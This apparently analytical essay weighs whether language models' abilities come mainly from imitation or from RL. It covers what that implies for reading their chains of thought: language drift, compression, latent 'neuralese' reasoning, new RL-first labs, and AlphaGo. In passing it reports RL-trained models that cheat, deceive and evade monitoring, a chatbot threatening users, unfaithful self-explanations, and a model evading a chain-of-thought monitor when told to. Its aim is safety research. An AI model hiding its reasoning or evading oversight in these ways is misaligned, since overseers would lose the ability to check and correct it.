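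Byrnes is asking where a model's abilities come from in total, while the table compares models that had nearly the same pretraining, so these figures do not refute him. The contribution of pretraining can stay the same while the contribution of later training grows. For predicting how the next model will differ from the last, however, that growth matters more than the total. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that later training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher.

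It is hard to say how much of the gain came from RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points out that heavier RL arrived within the same few months as longer chains of thought and more computing power at the time of use. Progress sped up around then on three of Epoch's four measures of capability, but not on the fourth, which is based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark. That benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setup that recent RL had not focused on. This is roughly what one would expect from Byrnes's account, in which RL improves the skills that models practise and imitation supplies the rest.

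### From imitation to readable text, and back again

Byrnes also infers from chains of thought that RL has had limited influence. Imitating human text produces readable text. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't stop the reasoning text from becoming more efficient and harder to read. If RL had remade the model, he argues, its chain of thought might look like a random string of word fragments from a dozen languages. Current chains of thought can be strange, but they are much closer to ordinary prose.

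Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind reasoned in the other direction in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in December 2025. He started from the premise that models get most of their abilities from imitation and concluded that their reasoning would stay legible for a while.

Using the two arguments to support each other would be circular. Shah's argument requires independent evidence that imitation dominates, such as the information estimate. Byrnes's requires some assurance that nothing else kept the text readable. Developers may add a KL penalty, fine-tune on tidy examples, or reward the model for sticking to one language, and any of these could keep it writing good English even after a great deal of RL.

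Critics of Byrnes also object that readable text can express ideas found in no human text. A strong Go player or a mathematician often reaches an insight through impressions they can't put into words, then writes it down in familiar terms. A model might likewise develop new internal concepts while its written reasoning remains grammatical, or gradually come to use an ordinary word in a new sense.

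Byrnes grants that this can happen on a small scale but argues that a complete transformation would be noticeable. If a teenager in her first number theory class became an expert, decades later, in the most abstract parts of the subject, her later notes would baffle her younger self even where they consisted of ordinary words. By contrast, mathematicians who read a language model's proof can usually fit it into concepts they already have or can look up in a textbook. Byrnes is mainly thinking of an AI result on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, and he notes that the companies did not release the chain of thought for some other results.

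This is a reasonable answer about wholesale change, but someone monitoring a model also needs to catch small changes. A single word with a private meaning could hide the step that matters. The argument also doesn't cover faithfulness. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 using the method taught in school. That explanation was easy to read because it resembled what people write, but it didn't match what the network did.

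### Whether the starting point decides

Two pseudonymous writers on language models, 1a3orn and nostalgebrist, place less weight than Byrnes on the amount of RL. They think the style in which a model reasons after RL depends largely on its style when RL begins. Developers set that starting style partly through "midtraining", which is further imitation on selected data between pretraining and RL. RL reinforces the reasoning a model used when it succeeded, so the model tends to keep the style it started with, whether clear or muddled.

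Their main evidence is a comparison across companies. After reading many chains of thought, nostalgebrist reports that those of OpenAI's o3 are much stranger than any from Google, xAI, DeepSeek or several other Chinese developers, although some of these developers' models are more capable and probably had more RL. If reward alone made text illegible, the models with the most RL should be the hardest to read. 1a3orn found that the clipped shorthand of DeepSeek V3.2 resembles hurried human notes, and suspects that OpenAI's GPT-5 models picked up o3's habits by imitating its reasoning, which would explain why related models share oddities.

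The mathematics of KL-regularised RL gives the hypothesis some support, because equally rewarded wordings keep their original proportions at the optimum. Chance drift and length penalties can still make initially clear reasoning less clear.

Bronson Schoen, a researcher who has studied o3's reasoning, objects that the comparison is confounded. A company whose models write clear chains of thought may have trained them to, deliberately or by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes such accidents. Unclear priorities at Anthropic left Claude Opus 4's reasoning exposed to the training signal, and a technical error did the same for a small number of Opus 4.6's training episodes. For Gemini and Grok, outsiders don't know what pressure the developers applied. Schoen therefore thinks those models are no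 evidence either way. Schoen also thinks the meanings of words drift by default under an outcome reward.

In reply, nostalgebrist argues that pressure on the text does not reliably make it clearer. OpenAI applied some to o3 during safety training, after the main RL stage, which made o3 repeat odd words more often. A theory that attributes the legibility of every legible model to hidden countermeasures is also very hard to test. Both objections seem fair, and comparing finished commercial models is unlikely to settle the matter. A controlled experiment could settle it by fine-tuning some copies of one pretrained model on clear reasoning and others on muddled reasoning, then giving them all the same long RL run with no reward or penalty on the text.

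### Human faults and reward-seeking faults

The same reasoning leads Byrnes to a claim about conduct. A model that gets its abilities from imitation should misbehave in ways that people do, because its outputs follow the human range. One that gets them from RL should tend toward ruthlessness, since RL reinforces whatever raises the score, including cheating and deception. (He excludes RL from human ratings, on the grounds that developers mostly use it to make models pleasant and it adds little ability.)

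Byrnes's example of the human kind is Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft released in Bing in 2023. He believes Microsoft trained it without RL. Sydney professed love to a journalist and threatened users, as an unstable person might. As an example of the other kind, 极客慢生活 describes research that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive and to evade monitoring, even in situations that the training had not covered.

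Byrnes expects current models to be a mixture that includes some decency from imitation. He expects further RL to dilute that decency, but doesn't know how fast. Developers can slow the process, for instance with inoculation prompting, telling a model during training that a shortcut is acceptable so that taking it doesn't teach a general habit of cheating. But if a comparatively small amount of RL already produces visible reward-seeking, he considers that a bad sign for models that will receive much more.

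Cohen and Hutter give a stronger defense of imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They ask whether an advanced system trained only to imitate people would take control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained such control, and that very few would accept extinction if they had it. A system that did both would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, which training strongly penalizes.

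The paper then answers six arguments to the contrary, including one from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argues that to predict people well, an imitator needs some internal part that decides what to think about. That part's goal would be accurate prediction, which it could best achieve by seizing the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would have learned about its own actions only from their effects inside the computation. A model of the world in which its choices affect nothing beyond the next prediction fits all that experience and is simpler than one in which they also affect things on Earth. The part would have no reason to adopt the more complicated model, and so no reason to attempt a takeover.

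Even if every step of the argument holds, its conclusion covers only pure imitators, which today's leading models are not. Once developers add an outcome reward, the goal of training is no longer to make the model indistinguishable from a person. Byrnes makes a weaker claim about models trained both ways, which is that they keep some of the safety of imitation as long as most of their ability comes from it.

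The sharpest objection was to that inference from quantity to character. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is facts that have no bearing on how it behaves, such as which pastry a particular bakery is famous for. Goals and habits of reasoning may take up very little information. A complete RL training program fits in about 500 lines of code. If RL mainly changes goals and habits of reasoning, its 0.01% could determine the model's character.

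Byrnes replied that pretraining teaches dispositions as well as facts. A model trained only on text will continue "I'm cold" with something about putting on a coat. If the model is connected to tools, the same expectation becomes a purposeful action copied from people. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some experimental support for both sides. It finds that the text about AI in a model's pretraining data affects how well the model behaves later, and that further training dampens this effect without removing it.

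The range of human text is also very wide. It includes the diaries of cruel people, texts in invented languages, and stories whose authors tried to make aliens as alien as possible. RL could select and exaggerate pieces of all these, and the result might not resemble any real person, even though people wrote every piece. Byrnes called this a reasonable position. It makes a human starting point less reassuring, because a model could stay within the range of human text and still be both malicious and hard to follow.

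### What to expect as reinforcement learning grows

On Byrnes's account, legibility should depend much more on the balance between imitation and reward than on ability. A model with better pretraining and the same amount of RL should reason about as readably as its predecessor. If developers instead kept the pretraining the same and used far more RL, the model's text should become stranger and its behavior more single-minded. Models should remain most competent where they have both human examples and automatic checks, as in debugging software. Byrnes considers it an open question whether automatic checks alone could make a model competent in a subject for which people have no concepts. If they could, he would have to give RL more credit.

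Under 1a3orn and nostalgebrist's hypothesis, by contrast, a model whose reasoning starts out readable should stay readable through much more RL. Where strange language does appear, it should pass from earlier models to later ones.

Both forecasts assume that imitation means imitating people. But distillation trains a model to imitate another model, and models also write a growing share of the text on the web. Byrnes counts training on an RL-trained model's chain of thought as RL for this purpose, even though the procedure is imitation.

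Greater spending on RL could also change the design of the networks. Pretraining is most efficient with architectures that process all the tokens of a text in parallel, where a long line of reasoning has to pass through written words. RL gains less from this parallelism because the model must write its attempts one token at a time. As RL takes a larger part of the budget, developers have less reason to avoid designs that carry long reasoning forward as hidden numbers instead of words. After a critic raised this point, Byrnes qualified his summary of Shah's forecast to say that chains of thought should stay legible for some time unless companies make some important change to how they train language models.

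## The view that reward erodes legibility unless something preserves it

Byrnes and Shah expect reasoning to stay readable because models learned it from people. The opposing view is that RL can erode this readability. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so nothing in it maintains the style that the model learned by imitation. Words may take on private meanings (language drift), penalties on length may favor terse notation (compression), or developers may change the architecture so that the model reasons in vectors inside the network instead of in text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes today's readable reasoning as lucky and lists both drift and a change of architecture among the threats to it.

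### Language drift

The drift argument now has a formal version. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measure how far a model π has moved from the reasoning and answers that people would write for a question *x*:

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This number is large when the model gives a very low probability to things that people often write. The paper proves that it can grow without limit during RL with an outcome reward, even if the average reward never falls. A model could replace every word of its carrying with nonsense, and as long as "95" still followed, its reward for 36 + 59 would be the same. Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit, because the loss rises as the model moves away from its examples. (If the examples are muddled, the limit allows muddled reasoning.)

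The proof shows only that reward permits drift. Something else has to cause it, such as sampling noise or a small advantage for one wording, and a KL penalty can counteract the drift.

A further theorem holds that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers cannot make frontier models easier to monitor without making them worse at their tasks. The theorem does not establish this, because the measure counts being right more often than people as drift. Suppose people get 36 + 59 right 90% of the time. A model that always writes out the carrying in plain English and is right 99.9% of the time has an LD of at least 0.37, and LD grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can account for the divergence. They reply that if a model wrote what people write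 on problems too hard for people, and still answered correctly, it would have to mean something different by those words. But the model could instead write correct reasoning in ordinary words, as a student does after learning to carry. They also leave open how much a given cap would reduce reward in practice.

The experiments in the paper are better evidence. Models drifted more under RL than under supervised fine-tuning when the task was new to them, meaning that RL could not simply elicit the right behavior from the base model. For instance, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school word problems came to confuse the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Its reasoning was all in ordinary English words, but one phrase no longer referred to what a reader would assume. Separate runs from the same starting model on the same data developed different habits, which suggests chance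 drift more than selection for a useful notation. It also means that a second model trained on the same tasks might be unable to read the first one's reasoning.

### What would count as evidence of drift

Bronson Schoen claims that words in commercial models' reasoning change their meanings under ordinary outcome rewards unless developers do something to prevent it. In versions of o3 from before the safety training, new terms appeared and existing ones shifted in meaning as RL went on. Schoen adds that people's private notes and the languages of isolated communities drift in this way too. Schoen does not claim that reward produces a new language, and attributes the long loops of repeated words in the released o3 mostly to the later safety training.

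Models whose reasoning stays clear are the obvious counterexample. Schoen suspects that developers trained some of them to write clearly, and argues that later models can inherit the effects of such training. If a developer starts a new model on an older model's reasoning, the new model picks up the effects of whatever training shaped the older one. Schoen guesses that every Anthropic model has in effect had its reasoning trained, either by accident or through inheritance from an earlier model. On this view, if a company's models suddenly begin to reason in tidy English, outsiders should ask what the company did to the reasoning text rather than assume that better training in general explains the change.

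But nostalgebrist objects that no finished model could count against this theory, because an unreadable model supports it and the developer of a readable one might have taken steps to keep it that way. For example, Schoen first cited measurements showing that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was illegible, then, when nostalgebrist reported that R1 was easy to read, pointed out that DeepSeek had trained it to be. Nostalgebrist argues that if the evidence from finished models is that confounded, both sides should stop drawing conclusions from it.

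Schoen's best reply is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without supervised reasoning examples that could have made its reasoning more readable, and whose developers reported poor readability. Even so, nostalgebrist finds it much easier to read than o3. 1a3orn adds that o3 and the GPT-5 models shouldn't count as separate cases, because the GPT-5 models probably inherited o3's style. 1a3orn also argues that a few new terms don't amount to a new language, since children easily invent more than that.

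The objection succeeds against Schoen's use of finished models, but the hypothesis itself is testable. It predicts what happens to the meanings of words over a run in which nobody trains the text, and a developer could check this directly by comparing saved copies of a model from the start and end of the run. The versions of o3 from before safety training are evidence of this kind, and so are Sullivan and Koller's experiments. But the same observation is still needed in several unrelated large models. Nobody has shown that o3 is typical, and nostalgebrist thinks legibility at current levels of ability could go either way, depending on details of the training setup.

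### Compression

Unlike drift, compression needs an incentive. Suppose developers subtract 0.0001 from the reward for every token, and a private shorthand saves 500 tokens without losing accuracy. Using the shorthand then increases the reward by 0.05, as much as the opaque method of addition gained from being more accurate. If the shorthand starts in 1% of attempts, the KL-regularized optimum raises its share to about 60% at *b* = 0.01, but only to 1.6% at *b* = 0.1. Since the same penalty applies in every run, every run should become terser, although the particular abbreviations may differ.

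Models may not need much training to do this. Sullivan and Koller describe earlier work in which prompting alone led models to compress text into a form that people could not read but models could still use.

But terse text can be legible. Mathematical notation, for example, is easier to check than prose for a reader who knows it. According to the article *GPT-6 Astra*, the benchmark organization ARC Prize saw OpenAI's model of that name write compact symbols for the rules, state and plans of the games it was solving. A glossary might make such notes legible, and a model could perhaps supply one. Schoen considers drift the harder case, which seems right because a reader can see that "c1" is an abbreviation but has no warning when a familiar word has changed its meaning.

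Short reasoning is also an ambiguous sign of lost legibility. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that a better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs fewer words. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and few people would conclude that Sol is much less interpretable. Still, shorter text gives a monitor less to read, whatever the cause. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning somewhat harder to monitor than Sol's, and mostly associated the decline with shorter, less informative text.

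### Why transformers reason in text

A change of architecture could make the text unnecessary, whereas drift and compression only change it. Current models need the text because a transformer, the standard design for language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, gives the example of Qwen3-235B, a large open model with 94 layers. Each layer involves about five sequential operations, so one pass allows about 470 steps in sequence. Later tokens can use the vectors computed for earlier ones, but only at the same depth or higher up the stack. The model has to write a token to send the result of a full pass back to the bottom, so a long calculation has to go through text.

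This restriction makes pretraining fast. Every token in a 10,000-token document is known in advance, so the computer can make the prediction at position 500 without first making the one at position 499. It runs the first layer at all 10,000 positions at once, then the second layer, and so on, finishing after 94 rounds.

If the final vector at each position fed into the first layer at the next one, the model could continue a line of thought without writing anything down. But position 2 could not begin until position 1 had passed through all 94 layers, so the document would take 940,000 rounds. AI chips get their speed from doing many calculations at once, and this would waste most of that speed. Developers could process many documents in parallel instead, but beyond a certain batch size, each extra document improves the model very little.

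RL does not offer the same saving, because even an ordinary transformer has to write its attempts one token at a time, so feeding a vector forward adds little delay. The ordinary transformer keeps some advantage, since it can still process the finished attempts in parallel when the weights are updated. But as RL takes a larger share of the budget, developers lose less by giving up parallel pretraining.

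Suppose the new design makes pretraining ten times as expensive and leaves the cost of RL unchanged. If developers spend about 100 times as much on pretraining as on later training, which was typical until recently according to the Aether post, total costs would be 9.9 times as high. With equal spending, they would be 5.5 times as high, and if RL takes nine-tenths of the budget, 1.9 times as high. So equal spending weakens the incentive to keep the transformer but is far from removing it.

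Reasoning in vectors instead of text could also help a model, because a vector can hold more information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector it replaces contains thousands of numbers. Much of that extra capacity may be useless, though. Text has another advantage that RL cannot easily erode, because models can imitate the vast amount of human reasoning written on the internet, and no comparable collection of reasoning in vectors exists.

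### How far latent reasoning has got

Reasoning in vectors instead of words is called latent reasoning, or neuralese. A team led by Shibo Hao developed an early design, Coconut (for "chain of continuous thought"). An ordinary model turns its final vector into probabilities, picks a token, and looks up that token's vector as its next input. Coconut skips these steps and uses the final vector itself as the next input, repeating this before it goes back to words. The team made it by fine-tuning an existing transformer, GPT-2, which took fewer resources than sequential pretraining would have. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that on one logic test, Coconut and a version of GPT-2 that reasoned in text both scored 98.8%, but Coconut used about a tenth of the tokens. On another test, Coconut scored 97% and the text version 77.5%, with Coconut using about a third of the tokens.

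GPT-2 was already a small, old model by then, and according to the Aether post, no such design had worked at scale as of late 2025. Since then, most progress has come from looped transformers, which pass each token through the same layers several times before producing the next one. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built one with 3.5 billion parameters that can run for as many loops as the user chooses. More loops improved its performance in mathematics and programming, but its score on a test of everyday common sense leveled off after about eight. Of two later open models that Raschka describes, Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times. He also describes SMELT, a September 2026 study that tested models of up to 54 billion parameters and estimated that looping reduces the training compute needed to reach the same loss by 7% to 18%.

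Looping a fixed number of times adds depth without removing the text. A model that loops twice can compute for about twice as long before each token, but it must still write the token. The full-bandwidth transformer, published in August 2026, is closer to Coconut because it passes each token's final vector to the next position alongside the written token. With a base model of 1 billion parameters, it shortened reasoning on mathematics problems, but the effect disappeared after further training to follow instructions.

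In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that GPT-6 Astra used looping, also called recurrent depth, which brought the issue to wide attention. According to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, neither confirmed nor denied the looping, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra must still write down most long reasoning. Some critics objected more to the precedent of trading monitorability for performance than to the amount of looping.

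Pachocki (2026) agrees that monitoring is getting harder and, in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons, none of which is a change of architecture. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down.

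That last reason fits neither side well. Pretraining is imitation, so here better imitation, not reward, reduces what a monitor can see. It also complicates Byrnes's expectation that a model with better pretraining would reason roughly as readably as its predecessor, because the text might be just as readable but contain less of the reasoning.

Reward may still affect whether anyone can interpret the vectors. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), which examines a model with more room for hidden reasoning than an ordinary transformer, raises the possibility that extensive outcome-based RL would make a model's internal representations much more opaque. According to *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026), some latent designs start by encoding written reasoning as vectors, so those vectors are at first connected to human reasoning steps. A long RL run could weaken that connection, just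 as it can make words drift from their usual meanings.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes models less safe

Nadav Brandes (2024), in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, takes arguments like these furthest, concluding that developers should not use RL to make models more capable. Brandes accepts RL from human ratings, because it mostly teaches a model to use its existing abilities helpfully, but objects to "open-ended" RL, which rewards solving hard problems by any route. A model trained only to predict human text has little reason to plan ahead, deceive strategically or go beyond human ability. Outcome rewards encourage planning, put no ceiling on ability, and give the model no reason to write what it is really thinking. Even if developers require its reasoning steps to look logical, the model might hide useful information in them.

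A reader replied that the alternative could be worse. For a given level of ability, the reader would rather have a weak network that learned by RL to reason in text than a strong one that reasons internally. For example, a large and a small model might both learn modular arithmetic, such as finding the remainder when 6 + 2 is divided by 5. The large one learns from examples to give the answer at once. The small one can't, so its developers use an outcome reward to teach it to work in writing. Both end up equally accurate, but the large model's method is hidden, while the small one depends on steps that people can read. Developers can check this dependence by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes, and they can paraphrase the steps to destroy any hidden code.

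Brandes rejected the comparison, arguing that the first priority should be to stay below a dangerous level of ability and that RL pushes models past it. Brandes and the reader were partly answering different questions. The reader agreed that adding RL to a particular model makes it riskier, and Brandes agreed that a system of simple language models reasoning in text is safer than one opaque model.

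The reply is convincing for the small model, which needs its written steps. It is less convincing for a frontier model, which may have both a strong network and a lot of RL training, and can do many tasks without writing. Even when a model needs the text, the words may not keep their usual meanings. But Brandes's worry about hidden codes has not been borne out so far. OpenAI found that Astra could evade monitoring under adversarial conditions, mostly when it was told to and on tasks that needed less reasoning, but saw no evidence of reasoning concealed inside ordinary-looking text.

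### What this view predicts

If drift is the default, a model's reasoning should become harder to understand over the course of an RL run, even when length isn't penalized. The effect should be largest on problems that the starting model could not solve, and repeated runs should produce different vocabularies. To test this, people or an early copy of the model could try to predict what a word refers to in a late copy's reasoning. If they still succeeded after a very long run on hard problems, with no KL penalty and no training on the text, that would be strong evidence against the drift argument.

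If a length penalty causes the compression, the reasoning should stop getting terser when developers remove the penalty. If it keeps getting terser at the same level of accuracy, something else is responsible.

If the architectural argument is right, developers will adopt designs that carry long reasoning forward in vectors as RL takes up more of their budgets. So far they have moved slowly. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) estimates how much reasoning a model's architecture allows between readable outputs, and finds that this has grown slowly in open-weight models, mostly along with the number of layers. Designs like the full-bandwidth transformer could increase it greatly. If RL dominates training for several years and the leading models still have to reason in text, then either the economic pressure was weaker than this view assumes, or the value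 of readable reasoning outweighed it. Redwood Research proposes that companies disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, which outsiders could judge for Astra only from an anonymous source and Pachocki's factor of two.

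## The view that systems should learn from experience, and the evidence from games

Both views so far treat a model's humanlike reasoning as worth keeping. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern RL, see it as a limit. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, and they expect such systems to end up reasoning in nonhuman ways.

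### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton argue partly from the supply of data. They say that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, and that progress from supervised learning alone is slowing. The claim about slowing now looks doubtful, because METR's analysis of the losses OpenAI published in November 2026 found them falling faster since February than in the years before. Silver and Sutton also point out that no existing text contains a theorem that nobody has yet proved. A model might still reach such a theorem, though, by combining steps that people have written down many times.

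Human judgment can also limit what a model learns. Suppose an expert rates cake recipes by reading them. A model trained on those ratings can't learn that a strange recipe is delicious if the expert assumes it isn't. If people bake the cake, eat it and report how it tasted, the model can learn that it is delicious. Silver and Sutton call a reward based on tasting the cake "grounded", because it depends on what happened. People can still provide grounded rewards, as long as they react to a result instead of predicting it.

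Finally, Silver and Sutton think it very unlikely that human language is the most efficient medium for reasoning. Language is enough, since a language model that writes tokens and reads them back can in principle carry out any algorithm, but they expect self-taught systems to find better media, perhaps using continuous quantities instead of words. They add that a model trained on human thoughts also learns human mistakes. A model trained 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, an idea that people got past by experimenting.

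The example from history is a good reason to test ideas against the world, but it doesn't show that better ideas require a different medium. Newton's mechanics was new, and he wrote it in a form other people could learn and check. A learner could go well beyond current human knowledge and still use strategies that people can understand.

The recent successes that Silver and Sutton cite also weaken the case for doing without human examples. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton write that it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians, but its proofs are in a formal language that people designed, which lets a computer check every step. Their other recent example,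 DeepSeek's work on reasoning, began with a model pretrained on human text.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems that move away from human thinking may be harder to interpret, and that agents pursuing long-term goals give people fewer chances to intervene. They also hope for some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behavior is upsetting people and change it. User feedback could gradually correct a bad reward by adjusting how the agent weighs signals such as heart rate or exam results. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which may slow AI progress.

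The second of these benefits depends on legibility more than the essay says. People can correct a reward only after they notice a problem, and they will notice it later if they can't follow what the agent is doing. The third benefit disappears when the agent can learn in a fast simulation.

### What Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab plan

Silver left Google DeepMind and became a director of a London startup, Ineffable Intelligence, in January 2026. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, also invested and offers its startups access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud for its computing infrastructure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google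 Cloud*.

*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two partners at one of the company's investors, describes the planned system as a "superlearner" with no pretraining, imitation or human data. It would learn everything from motor skills to science by acting in "a world built to teach it". This is RL from scratch, applied to intelligence in general. It faces the same problem as a randomly initialized language model trying to add 36 + 59. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. The company therefore needs environments in which some clumsy attempts do better than others. *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), by Lightspeed, another investor, mentions "engineering environments" but doesn't describe them.

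A third investor's post, Index Ventures' *The Superlearner*, lists language among the inventions the system would rediscover. This may be the most important part of the plan for legibility, because there is no reason to expect a language developed without human examples to resemble English. People would have to decipher it before they could read any of the system's reasoning.

By early December 2026, Ineffable had announced funding, staff and computing power but had not publicly shown a trained system. Its backers' statements about safety are vague. Index Ventures says it "pushed hard on governance" and was satisfied with Silver's answers, which it doesn't report. Lightspeed stresses that Silver has thought carefully about the consequences of such systems. Neither describes a method for understanding or controlling what a superlearner learns.

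Sutton founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that they aim to build an agent that keeps learning while in use and runs on about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the founders' main objection to language models is that the weights stop changing after training. Updating the weights after every new example would damage what the model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

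They propose two remedies. The first gives every weight its own step size, which the system also learns, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. The second keeps adding units with random weights, and ordinary training then tests whether the units are useful. Sutton and colleagues had already published a version of the second idea, called continual backprop, in *Nature*.

Oak Lab is more open to using human data than Ineffable is. Javed doesn't object to pretraining as long as learning continues afterwards, and Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". The founders are more skeptical of artificial worlds. They think the real world is so much more complicated than any program people could write that an agent should build its own simulator from experience and keep correcting it. This view is in tension with Ineffable's "world built to teach it",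 although the two companies' founders wrote the same manifesto.

Oak Lab had no new system to show by December either. Sutton described its progress as "a vision and inklings", and Javed expects early versions to perform worse than current models. They aim to run a trillion-parameter model on 20 watts, which Javed calls impossible with present hardware but plausible in five to ten years. Sutton's estimate assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months. At that rate it would improve about 100-fold in ten years, so the model would have to run on 2,000 watts today to reach the target. In five years it would improve only about tenfold.

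The founders have said little about safety. According to notes by galtay on a 2025 talk, Sutton expects superintelligent agents to be good for the world. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton rejects the idea that humans would become irrelevant, but gives no plan for oversight. Continual learning would make oversight harder. In the design Sutton presents in *The Oak Architecture*, the agent creates new abstractions throughout its life. Javed compares these to elite athletes' private terms for their movements, some of which never get a name. Even if people worked out what an agent's concepts meant, they would have to keep checking that the meanings hadn't changed.

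### Go with and without human games

Neither company offers results, so the best evidence comes from games, where researchers have tried both approaches. These experiments date from 2016 to 2023 and used specialized networks, so they are better evidence of how imitation and reward interact than of what current language models can do.

The first AlphaGo learned by imitation and then by RL. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it predicted the next move 57% of the time. They then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games.

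But AlphaGo also searched ahead before each move, and the original network was better at suggesting moves for that search to consider. The researchers thought this was because people choose among a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. This is an early example of the loss of variety that the KL-regularized formula predicts when the penalty is weak or absent.

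The version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol in 2016 was first trained on human games. Its best-known move, the 37th in the second game, is nevertheless often used as an argument for learning without people, and Lightspeed cites it as proof that a system can produce knowledge its makers lacked. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. Training on human games had made the move improbable but had not ruled it out, and search and self-play were enough for AlphaGo to find it.

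A year later, in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero, which began with random weights and the rules. At each turn, its network gives every legal move *a* a probability *p*(*a*) and estimates the final result as *v*, between −1 and 1. A search guided by these numbers runs 1,600 simulations and produces better move probabilities, π(*a*). When the game ends with result *z*, training lowers the loss

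$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\ln p(a)$$

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first term teaches the network to judge positions. The second is almost the same as the loss in imitation learning, except that the example to copy comes from the program's own search instead of a person. As the network improves, the search improves too and gives it better examples.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest version that had started from human games, by 89 to 11. The researchers rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning.

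| Program | Started from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days (2017) | No | 5,185 |

Master gained 1,119 of the 1,446 points in the rise from about 3,700 to more than 5,000, even though it used human games. The table therefore doesn't support Huang and Lin, who attribute the rise to the removal of human data. Master and AlphaGo Zero shared a better network design and training algorithm, and in a separate test the researchers found that two changes to the network were worth about 600 points each. The remaining 327 points between Master and Zero may not all be due to human games, because Master also relied on hand-designed inputs. Starting from human play probably did no good in the end, but it did much less harm than Huang and Lin's comparison suggests.

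The researchers also trained a network of the same design only to imitate human games. It was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. The imitator remained better at predicting professionals' moves, getting about 54% right, while AlphaGo Zero's network got about half. That gap is perhaps surprisingly small, given that AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game. This is presumably because many positions have one clearly good move that both people and programs find.

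AlphaGo Zero's openings also mixed human strategies with new ones. It rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that people play, and used some of them often for a while before dropping them for variations that were new to professionals. Reward led it to many human strategies because they work, and away from others when it found something better. It learned about ladders, long chases that can cross the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners are taught them early.

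### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People may be able to learn strategies they didn't invent. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* using AlphaZero, which extended the same method to chess and shogi. They extracted chess concepts from its network and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activations. Suppose AlphaZero's search finds one line of play much better than another. Call the network's activations along the better line *h*<sup>+</sup> and along the worse one *h*<sup>−</sup>. The researchers looked for a vector *v* that satisfies

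$$v\cdot h^+ \ge v\cdot h^-$$
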